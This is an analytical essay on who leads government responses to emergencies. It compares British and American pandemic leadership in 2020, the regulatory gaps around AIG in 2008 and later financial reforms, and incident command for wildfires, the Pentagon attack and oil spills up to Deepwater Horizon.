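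The prime minister was in charge of the response during the week that the modelling examines, so those deaths should not be blamed on the health department's ownership of the emergency. Johnson had been chairing COBR since early March and making the main decisions himself, and Hallett says that the lead department model had fallen away by then. The response was delayed because officials had too little testing to see the epidemic clearly, the government's strategy was to slow the virus rather than stop it, and the country's only pandemic plan dated from 2011 and concerned influenza.

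Divided ownership better explains what went wrong in February. Hallett thinks the Prime Minister should have taken the chair by February 18 at the latest, about two weeks before he did. As chair, he would have had more power to question the health department's assurances and get other departments moving. It is unclear whether Johnson would have used those two weeks well, since he took about three weeks to order a lockdown after taking the chair.

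### The centre takes over

The system still worked poorly at first after Downing Street took the lead. On March 16 Johnson set up four groups of ministers, covering health care, public services, the economy and international questions. Their remits soon overlapped, and they made conflicting decisions. Ministers chaired the groups meant to question their own departments, with Hancock chairing the one on health care. In March Munira Mirza, head of the Downing Street policy unit, had raised concerns that his department was overwhelmed, but the group gave others little chance to examine the department's supplies of ventilators and protective equipment. Michael Gove, the minister for the Cabinet Office, agreed that it was dangerous to let a department "mark its own homework".

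Alex Thomas, an expert witness on government, described the Cabinet Office's performance up to May 2020 as "chaotic". Late that month, after an internal review, Johnson replaced the groups with two committees, one to decide strategy and the other to carry it out, supported by a central taskforce of officials. This arrangement worked better and lasted for the rest of the pandemic. The government took about four months from the first COBR meetings to settle on it, largely because nobody had planned a structure for an emergency that might last more than a few weeks.

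### What Britain kept and what it changed

Hallett asked the government to abolish the lead department model for emergencies that affect the whole country, and to make the Cabinet Office responsible for preparing for them. The UK Government (2025) responded formally in January 2025, and the model remained in place. The new edition of the Amber Book, published that April, builds on the lead department's role and keeps it as the middle of three tiers, between local services and COBR.

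There is a good case for keeping one department in charge of planning for each kind of emergency. Most emergencies fit within one department's field. Pandemic planners also need to work closely with the doctors, laboratories and hospitals that will carry out the plan, and those answer to the health department. Moving planning out of that department could create a new gap between the people who write the plan and the people who use it.

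The UK has no numerical threshold for escalating an emergency from the lead department to COBR. According to the UK Government, officials should weigh an event's scale, complexity and context, and the outside scrutiny it attracts. They judge its severity by how many people and places it harms, how badly and for how long. They need not wait for harm, because British law defines an emergency as something that causes *or may cause* serious damage. An outbreak abroad can therefore qualify before the UK has its first case.

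Words such as "scale" and "complexity" leave room for the kind of hesitation Chertoff showed over the Catastrophic Incident Annex. A numerical threshold would not necessarily be better, because early case counts for a new disease are usually wrong, and in March 2020 they were several times too low. The threshold was not the main problem in Britain. COBR was already meeting in January, but the health secretary chaired it and it relied on what his department told it.

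The bigger change concerns the later phase of a crisis. The Amber Book separates the acute phase, when officials must make decisions within hours, from an enduring phase that may last for months. COBR handles the acute phase, and the default for the enduring phase is the pair of committees that Johnson's government settled on in May 2020. In its reply to the Inquiry's second report, the UK Government (2026) said that a Cabinet Office taskforce would support these committees in a pandemic. The Cabinet Secretary, the country's top civil servant, would name one official to be accountable for the taskforce, and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments would send liaison officers to it. Exercise Pegasus, a national pandemic exercise in the autumn of 2025, tested parts of this arrangement.

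The health department still leads Britain's pandemic strategy, which it published on the same day as that reply. The Cabinet Office has worked with it on a detailed plan for running a response, so the health department no longer prepares alone. But the border facilities, Hallett's strongest example, have to be built years before a pandemic, and the health department still has no power to order the Home Office to build them. The new arrangements also depend on someone deciding during the emergency that COBR should hand over to a taskforce. The Prime Minister of the day chooses the committees and can depart from the manual.

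### The United States: a lead that kept moving

American law also gave the health department the lead. In 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, Congress made the Secretary of Health and Human Services the leader of the federal public health and medical response to emergencies, while FEMA kept its general duty to coordinate the federal response to disasters. A severe pandemic is both a medical emergency and a national disaster, and the two laws did not clearly divide responsibility between the agencies.

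The health department discovered this before the pandemic. Between January and August 2019 it ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion with other federal agencies, a dozen states and many hospitals and local health offices. In the scenario, tourists brought a new influenza virus back from China, and it infected 110 million Americans, put 7.7 million in hospital and killed 586,000. The department's draft report that October found that officials were unsure what each agency should do, and that the health department, FEMA and FEMA's parent department were confused about who would lead. The health department's legal powers to direct the response were insufficient and sometimes conflicted with one another. States had trouble working out how to ask for supplies, much as Louisiana's parishes had in 2005.

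The exercise had ended less than five months before Chinese doctors reported the first cluster of cases, which left little time to act on it. It also dealt with influenza, for which vaccines and antiviral drugs play a large part. But who should lead did not depend on the virus, and settling it required no new equipment. The agencies could have agreed on who would lead in a few meetings, and Congress could have resolved the legal conflict if somebody had asked it to.

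In late January 2020, President Donald Trump created a White House task force under the health secretary, Alex Azar. On February 26, Trump gave the lead to Vice President Mike Pence. On March 13, Trump declared a national emergency, and a federal response plan dated the same day still named the health department as the lead federal agency. Six days later, FEMA took over running the response under Pence's task force. The case for using FEMA was strong because it had far more experience moving supplies than the health department did. But it had never led the response to a nationwide disease outbreak, and it took over during one with a plan that assigned the lead to the health department.

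| 2020 | Who led in Britain | Who led in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Late January | Health secretary, chairing COBR | Health secretary, chairing a White House task force |
| February 26 | Health secretary | Vice President |
| Early March | Prime Minister | Vice President |
| March 16–19 | Prime Minister, with four groups of ministers | Vice President's task force, with FEMA running operations |

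The two countries moved leadership of the response from the health department to the centre of government within about a week of each other, and neither had planned to. Both had recently weakened the central body that monitored such risks. John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, broke up the White House directorate for global health security in 2018 and spread its staff among other teams. Former members of the directorate argued that this deprived the government of an early warning. Tim Morrison, who led the combined team afterwards, replied that the work had continued under another name. The reorganisation by itself is weak evidence of harm, since nobody can say how the old office would have responded to the news from Wuhan.

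### The testing delay

Moving the lead caused confusion, but the most damaging American ownership gap in January and February was that no agency was responsible for turning a working laboratory test into hundreds of thousands of tests.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, designed a test in January. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, authorised it for emergency use on February 4, and the CDC sent kits to public health laboratories. Within days, many of them found that the kits gave positive signals for samples that contained no virus. CDC scientists later traced the fault to contamination in one component and poor design in another. Most of the laboratories could not use the kits until the end of February, when the FDA and the CDC let them leave out the most troublesome component.

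Hospitals and universities could have filled the gap, since many had the equipment and staff to make their own tests. The FDA normally let laboratories use tests they had developed themselves without its approval. But after the health secretary declared that the emergency justified special authorisations, the FDA expected these laboratories to apply for one before testing patients. The declaration, which was meant to speed things up, therefore made it harder for them to start. The FDA relaxed the rule on February 29. The large commercial laboratories began offering tests in the first days of March.

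The CDC, the FDA and commercial laboratories could each explain what they had done, and all three could do their own jobs reasonably well while the United States still ended up with hardly any tests. The CDC's job was to develop a test and supply public laboratories, and it was never equipped to test the whole population. The FDA's job was to judge the applications it received and keep bad tests off the market. Commercial laboratories had little reason to invest while the CDC's rules limited testing mostly to people who had been in China or in contact with a known case.

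At a House hearing on March 12, Representative Debbie Wasserman Schultz asked Robert Redfield, the CDC's director, who was in charge of making sure that people could get tested. Redfield did not name anyone. Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, then told her that the system was not set up to provide what the country needed, and called that "a failing". The next day, after the virus had been spreading in the United States for at least seven weeks, the health department put one of its senior officials, Admiral Brett Giroir, in charge of coordinating testing.

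The testing gap was easier to close than most ownership gaps, because the administration could have appointed Giroir as coordinator in January without a new law. It is less certain how much sooner tests would have arrived. A coordinator could have pressed the FDA to relax its rule and asked companies to prepare, but would still have faced the shortages of swabs and chemicals that held up testing long after March. The ownership gap was that nobody had the job of preparing an alternative, which is why the faulty kit and the strict rule did so much harm.

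In January 2021 GAO, the auditor that had criticised the response to Katrina, was still asking the health department for a comprehensive national testing strategy. A year later it added the department's leadership of public health emergencies to its High-Risk List of the federal activities most in need of reform. GAO cited failings that had persisted for more than a decade and through several emergencies, including unclear roles and responsibilities. It had made more than a hundred recommendations on the subject since 2007, and the department had not yet carried out most of them.

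Congress responded to the leadership problem in December 2022 by creating a permanent White House office for pandemic preparedness. President Joe Biden opened it in 2023, but the Trump administration left it largely unstaffed in 2025. Britain had similarly disbanded its ministerial committee on emergencies in 2019. Offices that prepare for rare events are easy to cut in the years between them, so a government that creates one cannot count on still having it when the next pandemic arrives.

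### The case against central control

The testing delay also supports Landau's argument for duplication. For most of February, the country depended on a single test designed by the CDC, and a fault in it disabled the public laboratories at the same time. If the FDA had allowed university laboratories to use their own tests from the start, the CDC's mistake would have mattered much less. Helen Chu, an infectious disease doctor in Seattle, had been collecting nasal swabs for a study of influenza and asked federal officials for permission to check them for the new virus. They refused because her laboratory was not certified to test patients. On February 25, Chu and her colleagues tested the swabs anyway and found the virus in a local teenager who had not travelled abroad. Regulators soon told them to stop. The rules they broke protect patients from unreliable results, but if Chu's team had followed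 them, it would not have found that the virus was already spreading in the city.

In Britain, putting the centre in charge had a different drawback. In the spring and summer of 2020, Johnson relied on a small group of senior ministers and a taskforce. The full Cabinet often met to approve what others had already decided, in one case a few hours before the public announcement of England's second lockdown. Helen MacNamara, the deputy cabinet secretary, told the Inquiry that the smaller group missed arguments that other departments would have made. She said that hardly any women spoke in the room, and that ministers and advisers gave little thought to how lockdown would affect victims of domestic abuse. Johnson accepted that men dominated too many meetings, but denied that his government had ignored the effect on women.

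In Wales, by contrast, the full Cabinet took the decisions throughout, and Hallett found only two occasions when the First Minister had to settle a disagreement. She describes the Welsh Cabinet as effective and inclusive, but it did not always act quickly. On October 5, 2020, advisers told Welsh ministers that they needed tougher restrictions, and the ministers brought in a two-week lockdown on October 23.

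Scotland did best that autumn. It quickly imposed strict measures in the areas with the most infections, cases rose more slowly, and it avoided the nationwide lockdown that England entered on November 5. A small circle around the First Minister, Nicola Sturgeon, often made Scotland's decisions, so its record supports local control but not wider consultation. In Northern Ireland, ministers from rival parties quarrelled and agreed to four weeks of restrictions when their advisers wanted six. When the faster-spreading Alpha variant arrived at the end of the year, all four governments made the same mistake of waiting until infections had reached a critical level, even though each made its own decisions.

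In the United States, local governments imposed some of the earliest restrictions. Six counties around San Francisco Bay ordered their residents to stay at home on March 16, 2020, three days before the rest of California and while the federal government was still issuing advice. In New York, Mayor Bill de Blasio told city residents on March 17 to prepare for a similar order, and Governor Andrew Cuomo responded that only the state could issue one. Cuomo announced a statewide order on March 20. New York City probably had many more infections than San Francisco by then, which limits the comparison, but the mayor and governor were at odds over who controlled the decision for several days while infections were multiplying.

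States acting independently did worst at buying scarce equipment. In March, Trump told governors to try to get ventilators and other supplies themselves. They then bid against one another, and sometimes against FEMA, for the same machines, which Cuomo compared to an online auction. A county can order its residents to stay at home on its own, but competing for ventilators does not increase the supply, and fifty states bidding separately mostly raised the price.

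## AIG in 2008: a company whose main risk no financial regulator owned

Each American state regulates the insurance companies based there. This suits a company that only sells insurance, but by 2008 American International Group (AIG), the world's largest insurer, was also in several other businesses. It had more than $1 trillion in assets and 76 million customers in over 130 countries. That September, a unit that no insurance regulator supervised brought it within hours of bankruptcy.

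### Who supervised what

*The AIG Rescue, Its Impact on Markets, and the Government’s Exit Strategy* (2010), a report by the Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress set up to oversee the bailout money, describes how states divided the supervision of AIG's insurers. Texas led on life insurance, Pennsylvania on property and casualty insurance, New York on personal insurance and Delaware on specialised cover. A lead state coordinated the others' examinations but could not give them orders. The states looked at the parent company only where its affairs affected the insurers.

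The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), the federal agency for savings banks (thrifts), also supervised the companies that owned them. It supervised AIG's parent company because AIG had opened a savings bank in 2000. The bank had $1.1 billion in assets, about a thousandth of the group's total before the crisis.

AIG Financial Products, a London-based unit that dealt in derivatives, including credit default swaps, was separate from AIG's insurers and its savings bank. In 2000 Congress had exempted these swaps from regulation by the federal securities and commodities regulators. The official inquiry into the financial crisis found that the states could not regulate them either, although they resembled insurance (Insurance Journal, 2011). In January 2007 the French bank regulator, which coordinated AIG's supervision in Europe, accepted OTS's oversight as equivalent to European supervision. That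 exempted the London unit from most British and European supervision but gave OTS no new powers.

Whether OTS could have stopped the unit is disputed, and the Panel's report supports both sides. It states that OTS had the power and the duty to make AIG reduce its risks, but it also states, citing a conversation with OTS staff, that the swaps lay outside the agency's authority. Finn (2010), an OTS regional director, defended the agency in *Statement of Michael E. Finn regarding American International Group*. He argued that Congress had given OTS power over parent companies to protect savings banks and their depositors, and that the London unit never did business with AIG's savings bank.

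This defence is only partly convincing. OTS had been reviewing the London unit since 2004, and in March 2006 it told AIG's board about weaknesses in the unit's stress testing. Scott Polakoff, the agency's acting director, later told Congress that OTS should have directed AIG to stop selling the swaps before December 2005, when AIG chose to stop selling most of them. His testimony suggests that OTS had some influence over the swaps. The law did not forbid OTS to examine them, but it gave the agency little reason to ask whether they could ruin the whole company, and no other regulator had that job.

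### What AIG had sold

In a credit default swap, the seller collects regular payments and promises to cover the buyer's losses if a particular bond or loan goes unpaid. This works much like insurance, but AIG's contracts also let buyers demand collateral (cash held as security) when the bond's price or AIG's own credit rating fell.

At its peak in 2007, the London unit had sold such protection on $527 billion of debt. The dangerous part was the much smaller $72 billion that, at the end of September 2008, covered securities assembled from mortgages and other loans. About three-quarters of those securities had some exposure to subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit. Only 125 of the unit's roughly 44,000 contracts drove its losses.

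AIG's models estimated how likely the insured securities were to default, and those estimates were nearly right. The first loss from a default, $15 million, came in the last quarter of 2008. But the models did not account for collateral. When the securities lost value, buyers of the insurance demanded cash, and paying it weakened AIG. Rating agencies then lowered AIG's rating, which entitled the buyers to more cash. OTS also overlooked the collateral terms. "We missed the impact," C.K. Lee, who ran the OTS team responsible for AIG, admitted in ProPublica's *Was AIG Watchdog Not Up To The Job?*.

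The insurers were a second drain on AIG's cash. They lent out their bonds in return for cash, and AIG put much of that cash into mortgage securities that it could not sell quickly when borrowers returned the bonds and wanted their cash back. New York's insurance department noticed the mortgage purchases in mid-2006 but did not object, because the securities had the highest credit rating. Texas found them in mid-2007, and the state regulators began working with AIG to wind down the lending programme. By September 2008 they had cut it from $76 billion to $58 billion, which was not enough to prevent a run.

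Texas also warned OTS at a meeting of AIG's supervisors in November 2007, first in a presentation and then in private. OTS had set up these annual meetings so that regulators could share what they knew. The Congressional Oversight Panel found that OTS did not follow up on the warning.

### September 2008

On July 29, AIG's chief executive, Robert Willumstad, asked Timothy Geithner whether AIG could borrow from the Fed as banks do. Geithner was president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the part of the central bank that deals with Wall Street. He thought a loan would make a run on the company more likely. On September 9, Willumstad warned Geithner to expect further losses.

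On Friday, September 12, AIG told the New York Fed that it had $8 billion in cash and might have to pay out $18.6 billion the following week if the rating agencies downgraded it. It also told the Treasury and New York's insurance regulators that it was running short of cash. They all now knew that AIG might fail, but most had no power to lend it money.

| Body | What it could do | What it could not do |
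|---|---|---|
| OTS | Shield the savings bank from its parent | Lend to AIG |
| State insurance regulators | Protect the insurers, or let AIG draw on their assets | Lend public money |
| Treasury | Advise and coordinate | Provide funds, until Congress passed a new law on October 3 |
| Bankruptcy court | Hold off many of the parent company's creditors | Cover the insurers, or stop swap buyers from seizing collateral they held |
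| Federal Reserve | Lend in an emergency, against security | Supervise AIG |

Over the weekend, senior officials focused on saving Lehman Brothers, an investment bank that was also about to fail. New York's insurance department considered letting AIG take $20 billion from its insurance subsidiaries. Fed officials told AIG not to be optimistic about a loan, and two bank chiefs assured the New York Fed that private firms would find a solution. AIG's estimate of the cash it needed rose from $20 billion on Friday to $40 billion on Saturday evening and, by Willumstad's account, $60 billion on Sunday.

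Lehman filed for bankruptcy early on Monday, September 15, and Geithner asked Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase to organise a private loan for AIG. That morning Brian Peters, a senior official at the New York Fed, reminded colleagues by e-mail that the Fed had no supervisory authority over AIG, so "we are NOT holding ourselves out as responsible". That afternoon three agencies cut AIG's rating, which triggered another $20 billion in payments.

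By Tuesday morning the banks had given up. Geithner, Fed chairman Ben Bernanke and Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson decided on a conference call that bankruptcy would be worse than a loan. The Fed's board voted 5–0 to use a rarely invoked power to lend in "unusual and exigent" circumstances. The New York Fed added a $10 billion cushion to the $75 billion loan that the banks had drafted. Its security staff walked to AIG's headquarters and carried back share certificates as collateral. In return for the $85 billion loan, the government took a claim to 79.9% of the company, and Paulson told Willumstad to resign. OTS heard about these decisions but had no say in them, and it lost its authority over the parent company once the deal closed.

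Geithner and the other officials maintained that they had only two choices, to let AIG fail or to save it whole. The Panel argued that they could have pressed earlier for a private rescue, or made AIG's trading partners accept less than full payment. Geithner replied that a private deal had never been likely, and that anything short of full payment would have spread panic. His reply seems plausible for the days after Lehman's collapse, but Willumstad had raised AIG's need for cash seven weeks earlier, when more options were open. A regulator responsible for the whole group could have used that time to find out how much cash AIG needed, which the banks still could not work out on the last night. It might not have prevented the losses themselves, and the Panel also doubted that it would have.

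### The repair of 2010

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 abolished OTS, moved the supervision of savings banks' parent companies to the Fed and brought most swaps under federal regulation. It also created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, whose job includes finding risks that fall between regulators. The council's voting members are the Treasury Secretary, who chairs it, the heads of eight federal regulators and an independent insurance expert. By a two-thirds majority that includes the Secretary, the council can designate a financial company that is not a bank for supervision by the Fed. It has little other power. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) explains that the council can recommend that a regulator act, or that Congress do so if no regulator has the authority.

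The Act also set out who decides whether the government should take over a large, failing financial company when ordinary bankruptcy would endanger the financial system. Two-thirds of the Fed's board and two-thirds of the board of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, must recommend a takeover. The Treasury Secretary then decides after consulting the President. For an insurance group, the director of a new Federal Insurance Office takes the place of the FDIC's board. The FDIC takes over the parent company, keeps essential operations running and imposes the losses on shareholders and creditors. The company can object in court, but the judge has only 24 hours to rule.

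Congress also barred the Fed from lending to rescue a single failing company, so officials could not repeat the AIG loan under the same power. This makes the new procedure more important.

### A weekend in March 2023

The clearest test of a fixed decision procedure involved a similar rule that Congress wrote for banks in 1991. The FDIC must normally deal with a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, so depositors can lose money they hold above the insured limit of $250,000. The systemic risk exception lifts this requirement. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Fed's must recommend it in writing, and the Treasury Secretary, after consulting the President, must find that the cheapest course would do serious economic harm, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2024).

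Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday, March 10, 2023, and Signature Bank failed that weekend. By Sunday evening the three bodies had invoked the exception and guaranteed every deposit at both banks. Unlike in 2008, officials did not have to work out who could act. The case was also easier because both banks were far smaller than AIG and the FDIC already had the power to take them over.

GAO concluded that the decision had probably prevented further instability, according to ABA Banking Journal's *GAO* (2025). GAO also warned that protecting all deposits gives banks and depositors less reason to be careful. The FDIC estimates that it absorbed $16.7 billion in losses that would otherwise have fallen on uninsured depositors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026).

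The procedure did nothing to prevent the failures. Both banks had clear supervisors, but GAO found that the supervisors had not escalated their action in time. The council had made recommendations about interest-rate risk, one of the causes, in its annual reports. GAO later suggested that the council use the failures to examine how it follows up on its recommendations. In June 2026 the Fed had still not carried out any of GAO's five priority measures, which include stronger bank supervision, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026).

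### A council that can only recommend

The council designated AIG in July 2013 and removed the designation in September 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Assistance for AIG* (2017). It has designated four companies in all, and by 2018 none was still designated. Removal can be a success if it rewards a company for becoming less dangerous, but it can also result from a change in the council's membership when the company has hardly changed.

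The council has used its formal power to recommend reforms to a regulator only once, for money market funds in 2012, and Congress has not acted on any of the council's recommendations for new laws. GAO's *Financial Regulation* (2016) found that responsibilities remained fragmented among agencies with overlapping powers, and that the 2010 Act had left this structure generally unchanged. GAO later repeated the criticism in its High-Risk List, according to CUCollaborate's *GAO*, an article for credit unions.

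Designation is becoming harder. In March 2026 the council voted unanimously to propose a return to its 2019 approach, which looks at risky activities across the market before it considers single companies (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). This has some logic, since the swaps were an activity and regulating them in 2005 would have done more than giving AIG another supervisor. But it relies on the existing regulators to act on what the council finds.

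The council's committee on designations did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required a meeting every quarter, according to CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026). The council explained that it had no company to consider. The inspectors general who audit the council accepted this because other committees were watching for threats, and suggested changing the charter. The full council met on September 29, 2026, when it judged the financial system resilient and approved a budget of $9.3 million for the coming year, according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026).

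A council that spots gaps would have helped with AIG only if somebody had acted on what it found. Supervisors already had a forum for sharing warnings at their November 2007 meeting, where OTS heard a warning from Texas, but no action followed. The 1991 rule, by contrast, assigns the decision to named people, but it applies only once a bank has failed.

### Why keep several regulators

Merging the regulators into one would remove the gaps between them, but no other regulator could then correct that agency if it grew too close to the industry or shared the industry's mistakes. In 2007 AIG, its auditor and the rating agencies all accepted the same assumptions about mortgage securities, and a single regulator might well have accepted them too. The lending programme gives some support to Landau's case for redundancy, since the Texas regulator acted on purchases that the New York regulator had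 seen a year earlier and let pass.

AIG also shows how a company can exploit such a system. The crisis inquiry concluded that AIG had chosen a weak federal regulator, OTS, which it could do by opening a small savings bank. Having several regulators protects against capture only if the company cannot choose which one supervises the whole group.

Coordination also has a political drawback. The Congressional Research Service points out that a council chaired by the Treasury Secretary may give the Treasury more control over independent regulators, and that the council's priorities can reverse with each administration, as they have on climate change. The systemic risk exception limits this danger because the Secretary cannot invoke it without the two boards, but this also lets either board block a rescue by withholding its votes.

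## Wildfires and oil spills: naming the person in charge before the emergency

When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, regulators knew who had to decide what to do because Congress had settled that in 1991. American fire crews and oil spill crews rely on the same principle in emergencies that leave less time to confer. Fire crews have rules that establish within minutes who commands at the scene. The rules for oil spills go further and name the person in charge before a spill happens.

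### The California fires of 1970

Wildfires in California killed 16 people, destroyed 700 buildings and burned more than half a million acres over 13 days in 1970, according to FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System*. The fire services helped one another as best they could, but fires kept crossing from one service's territory to another's. The U.S. Forest Service's *Incident Command System (ICS)* lists what went wrong. The services had incompatible radios, used different words for the same things and hardly planned together. Some supervisors had too many people reporting to them, and lines of authority were unclear. Probably the worst problem, in the Forest Service's view, was that objectives were vague or missing, so crews on the same fire could work towards different goals.

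In 1971 Congress gave the Forest Service money to design something better, and state, county and city fire services in Southern California joined the work the next year. Their programme, FIRESCOPE, produced the incident command system for running a single fire and a separate system for sharing engines and crews when several fires burn at once. The partners agreed on common terms in 1976 and used parts of the command system on real fires in 1978. In 1982 they first tested the whole arrangement in an exercise called Top Hat, which simulated several major fires in peak season. Although these services fought the same kind of fire in the same region every year, they needed about a decade to agree on how to do it together.

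### Who commands, and for how long

The incident command system divides the work into five functions: command, operations, planning, logistics and finance. One person may handle all five on a small fire, while the commander of a large one can appoint chiefs for the other four. The commander remains responsible for any function not delegated, so a task is less likely to be left without an owner.

The first qualified person to arrive takes command and announces it. A more senior officer who arrives later does not automatically take over. To hand over command, the outgoing commander briefs the incoming one on what has happened, what the objectives are, who is working where and what help is on its way. They then tell everyone when the change takes effect, and the first commander remains in charge until then. At the Superdome in 2005, by contrast, Guard officers stopped planning an evacuation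 when they heard that someone else would take over.

The commander also approves an action plan for each work period, often 12 or 24 hours long. The plan states the objectives and who will do what, and the staff write a new one before the next period begins. Where legal powers overlap, the unified command writes a single plan and one operations chief carries it out, so crews get one set of orders.

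Moynihan (2007) points out in *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina* that the system requires loyalty to the command without specifying who should hold it. On most fires, this is obvious from whose land is burning and who arrived first. It is less obvious when a city, a state and several federal agencies all have a case for taking command.

### The evidence from fires and a bombing

Moynihan used after-action reports, interviews and testimony to compare the responses to two California fires, the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, the attack on the Pentagon and Hurricane Katrina. The fires are a hard test of the system because the crews who fought them knew it best.

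The Laguna fire of 1993 at one point burned 100 acres a minute, and it destroyed 441 homes, though nobody died. The county and city fire departments set up a unified command, but two other major fires had already drawn off engines and crews, and responders could not hold a line against the fire until its third day. The Cedar fire of 2003 began in a national forest, where the Forest Service took command. It spread to state-protected land and by the next morning had reached San Diego, whose fire department lacked officers with training or experience in the command system. Additional commands sprang up, and plans went out of date before anyone could act on them. A review of that season's fires in Southern California found that plans rarely stayed valid for more than six hours.

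Many firefighters acted on their own during those hours. They insisted that "independent action", which served the commander's known intent when there was no working command, was different from "freelancing", which ignored a working command. The distinction is sensible but hard to enforce. Commanders worried that crews who had acted alone and thought the command had failed them would be reluctant to rejoin it.

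In Oklahoma City, the speed of events was less of a problem than a possible dispute over who should lead. The bomb killed 168 people in a federal building, so FEMA had a claim to run the response and at first wanted to. Attorney General Janet Reno ordered it to assist instead. The city's fire chief, Gary Marrs, commanded the rescue while the FBI controlled the crime scene. The two commands could easily have competed for control, but they did not because the FBI accepted that rescue came first and Marrs promised that his firefighters would take care to preserve evidence. Bob Ricks, the senior FBI agent, had seen relations between the bureau and local police break down at Waco, Texas, and was determined not to let that happen again.

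Moynihan concludes that the system works best when the emergency covers a manageable area, develops slowly enough for a command to form, and involves responders who already know and trust one another. It is poor at integrating strangers. Thousands of volunteers came forward in Oklahoma City, and some left or had to turn back because nobody could process them in time.

Five cases can't show how much of a good result comes from the command system and how much from an easier emergency. Moynihan acknowledges that strong evidence is lacking on whether the system suits every kind of crisis, and later work has not fully settled the question. *The structure of effective governance of disaster response networks*, for example, builds a model of an effective network from the answers of 25 of the country's most highly qualified incident commanders. The model is a useful account of what experienced people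 believe works, but the study does not compare outcomes.

### The Pentagon, September 11, 2001

At 9:38 a.m. American Airlines Flight 77 hit the Pentagon, killing everyone on board and 125 people in the building. Several agencies could have claimed command of the response, since the Pentagon is a military site under the direct control of the Secretary of Defense and the attack was a federal crime. But the building is in Arlington County, Virginia, which covers less than 26 square miles and had 266 career firefighters. James Schwartz, the county fire department's assistant chief for operations, commanded the response for ten days.

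Schwartz arrived within ten minutes, according to Arlington Public Library, and set up a command post near the crash. His chief, Edward Plaugher, came soon afterwards and could have taken over. Plaugher judged that Schwartz had more recent experience running incidents and that he would be more useful outside the command himself, so he left Schwartz in charge.

Schwartz delayed forming a unified command because he thought events were moving too fast for joint decisions. At 6 p.m. he gathered the main organisations, explained the system and the basis of his authority, and told them how they would move to a unified command. Many responders, particularly those from the military, had never worked this way. He also gave FEMA a seat in the unified command, although local commanders often feared that the agency would push them aside. He wanted FEMA's expertise and wanted to know where the agency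 was. Schwartz later said that FEMA and perhaps others "would have driven a truck through" any gap the county had left at the start.

After the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, Plaugher and his colleagues at the department had worked with the federal Public Health Service to build the country's first local team for responding to terrorism. The department handed the site to the FBI at 7 a.m. on September 21, when the fire was officially out.

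No rescuer died, but much of the response was chaotic in ways that better command could not fix. Cell phones failed, radio channels were overloaded, and in the first hours messengers on foot were at times the most reliable way to communicate, according to the Herald-Standard's *Report lauds response to Pentagon calls for better communication*. Units also arrived without orders, which complicated command.

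Luck helped too. The plane struck a newly renovated section where about 850 people were working, instead of the 5,000 it could hold, and responders had one accessible site to secure. Most victims died at once, so even a perfect response could have saved few of them. The favourable assessment also comes largely from people who took part. Arlington County commissioned the main review, which drew on interviews with about 475 participants, and senior representatives of the organisations involved checked the draft. Still, the reviewers reported faults freely, and nobody seems to have disputed who was in charge.

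### Oil spills: a coordinator chosen by the map

The United States wrote its first National Contingency Plan for oil spills in 1968, after the tanker *Torrey Canyon* spilled 37 million gallons off England. The plan, a set of federal regulations, settles much of the question of who leads. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) provides the federal on-scene coordinator for inland spills, and the Coast Guard provides one for coastal spills. Both agencies must choose their coordinators in advance. There are about 230 for the inland zone and 36 for the coast, according to FEMA's *Federal On-Scene Coordinators*. If another federal official arrives first, that official should coordinate the early work, under the rule reprinted in J. J. Keller's *Response operations* (2025).

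The federal coordinator works in a unified command with a state coordinator and the company responsible for the spill. Unlike members of an ordinary unified command, the federal coordinator has the final authority to decide.

The company responsible for an oil spill pays for the clean-up and the damage, and usually does much of the work under the coordinator's supervision. The company knows its own equipment, and the government does not have to sue later to recover costs the company has already paid. If a spill substantially threatens public health or welfare, the coordinator must direct the whole response.

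Part of this strength dates from the *Exxon Valdez* spill. On March 24, 1989, the tanker ran onto a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil, which spread over 3,000 square miles. Residents had feared such an accident for years, though many had come to discount it, according to the Alaska Oil Spill Commission (1990). Six contingency plans covered a spill there, including one from Exxon and one from the state, but the response was slow to start. GAO's *Exxon Valdez Oil Spill* warned that without leadership the country would continue with a scattered approach.

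Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, and the EPA rewrote the National Contingency Plan in 1994. The new version gave the coordinators more power to direct the response at the scene. It also created committees of federal, state and local staff to write a plan for each stretch of coast. It required planners to consider the worst possible spill, because earlier planners had underestimated how large a spill might be.

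### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and left a BP well leaking about a mile below the surface of the Gulf of Mexico. The oil flowed until July 15, by which time some 44,000 people were working on the response. *Decision-Making Within the Unified Command*, a draft by the staff of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, gives the fullest account of who made the decisions. It relies heavily on interviews with Coast Guard officials, so governors and parish leaders might well describe some events differently.

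Nobody had to ask whether the Coast Guard or the EPA should lead the response. Captain Joseph Paradis, the Coast Guard officer responsible for that part of the coast, was the first coordinator, and Rear Admiral Mary Landry took over as the response grew.

Bringing in national leadership took longer because it depended on someone's judgement. The head of the Coast Guard may declare a "spill of national significance" when a spill is so complex that it needs "extraordinary coordination", and can then appoint a national incident commander. Nobody had ever used this power. For the first nine days responders believed that BP would get the well under control, and at least one senior officer hesitated to open more command posts because he thought the oil would stay offshore. BP's estimate that 1,000 barrels a day were leaking stood until April 28, when government scientists raised it to 5,000, and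 the declaration came the next day.

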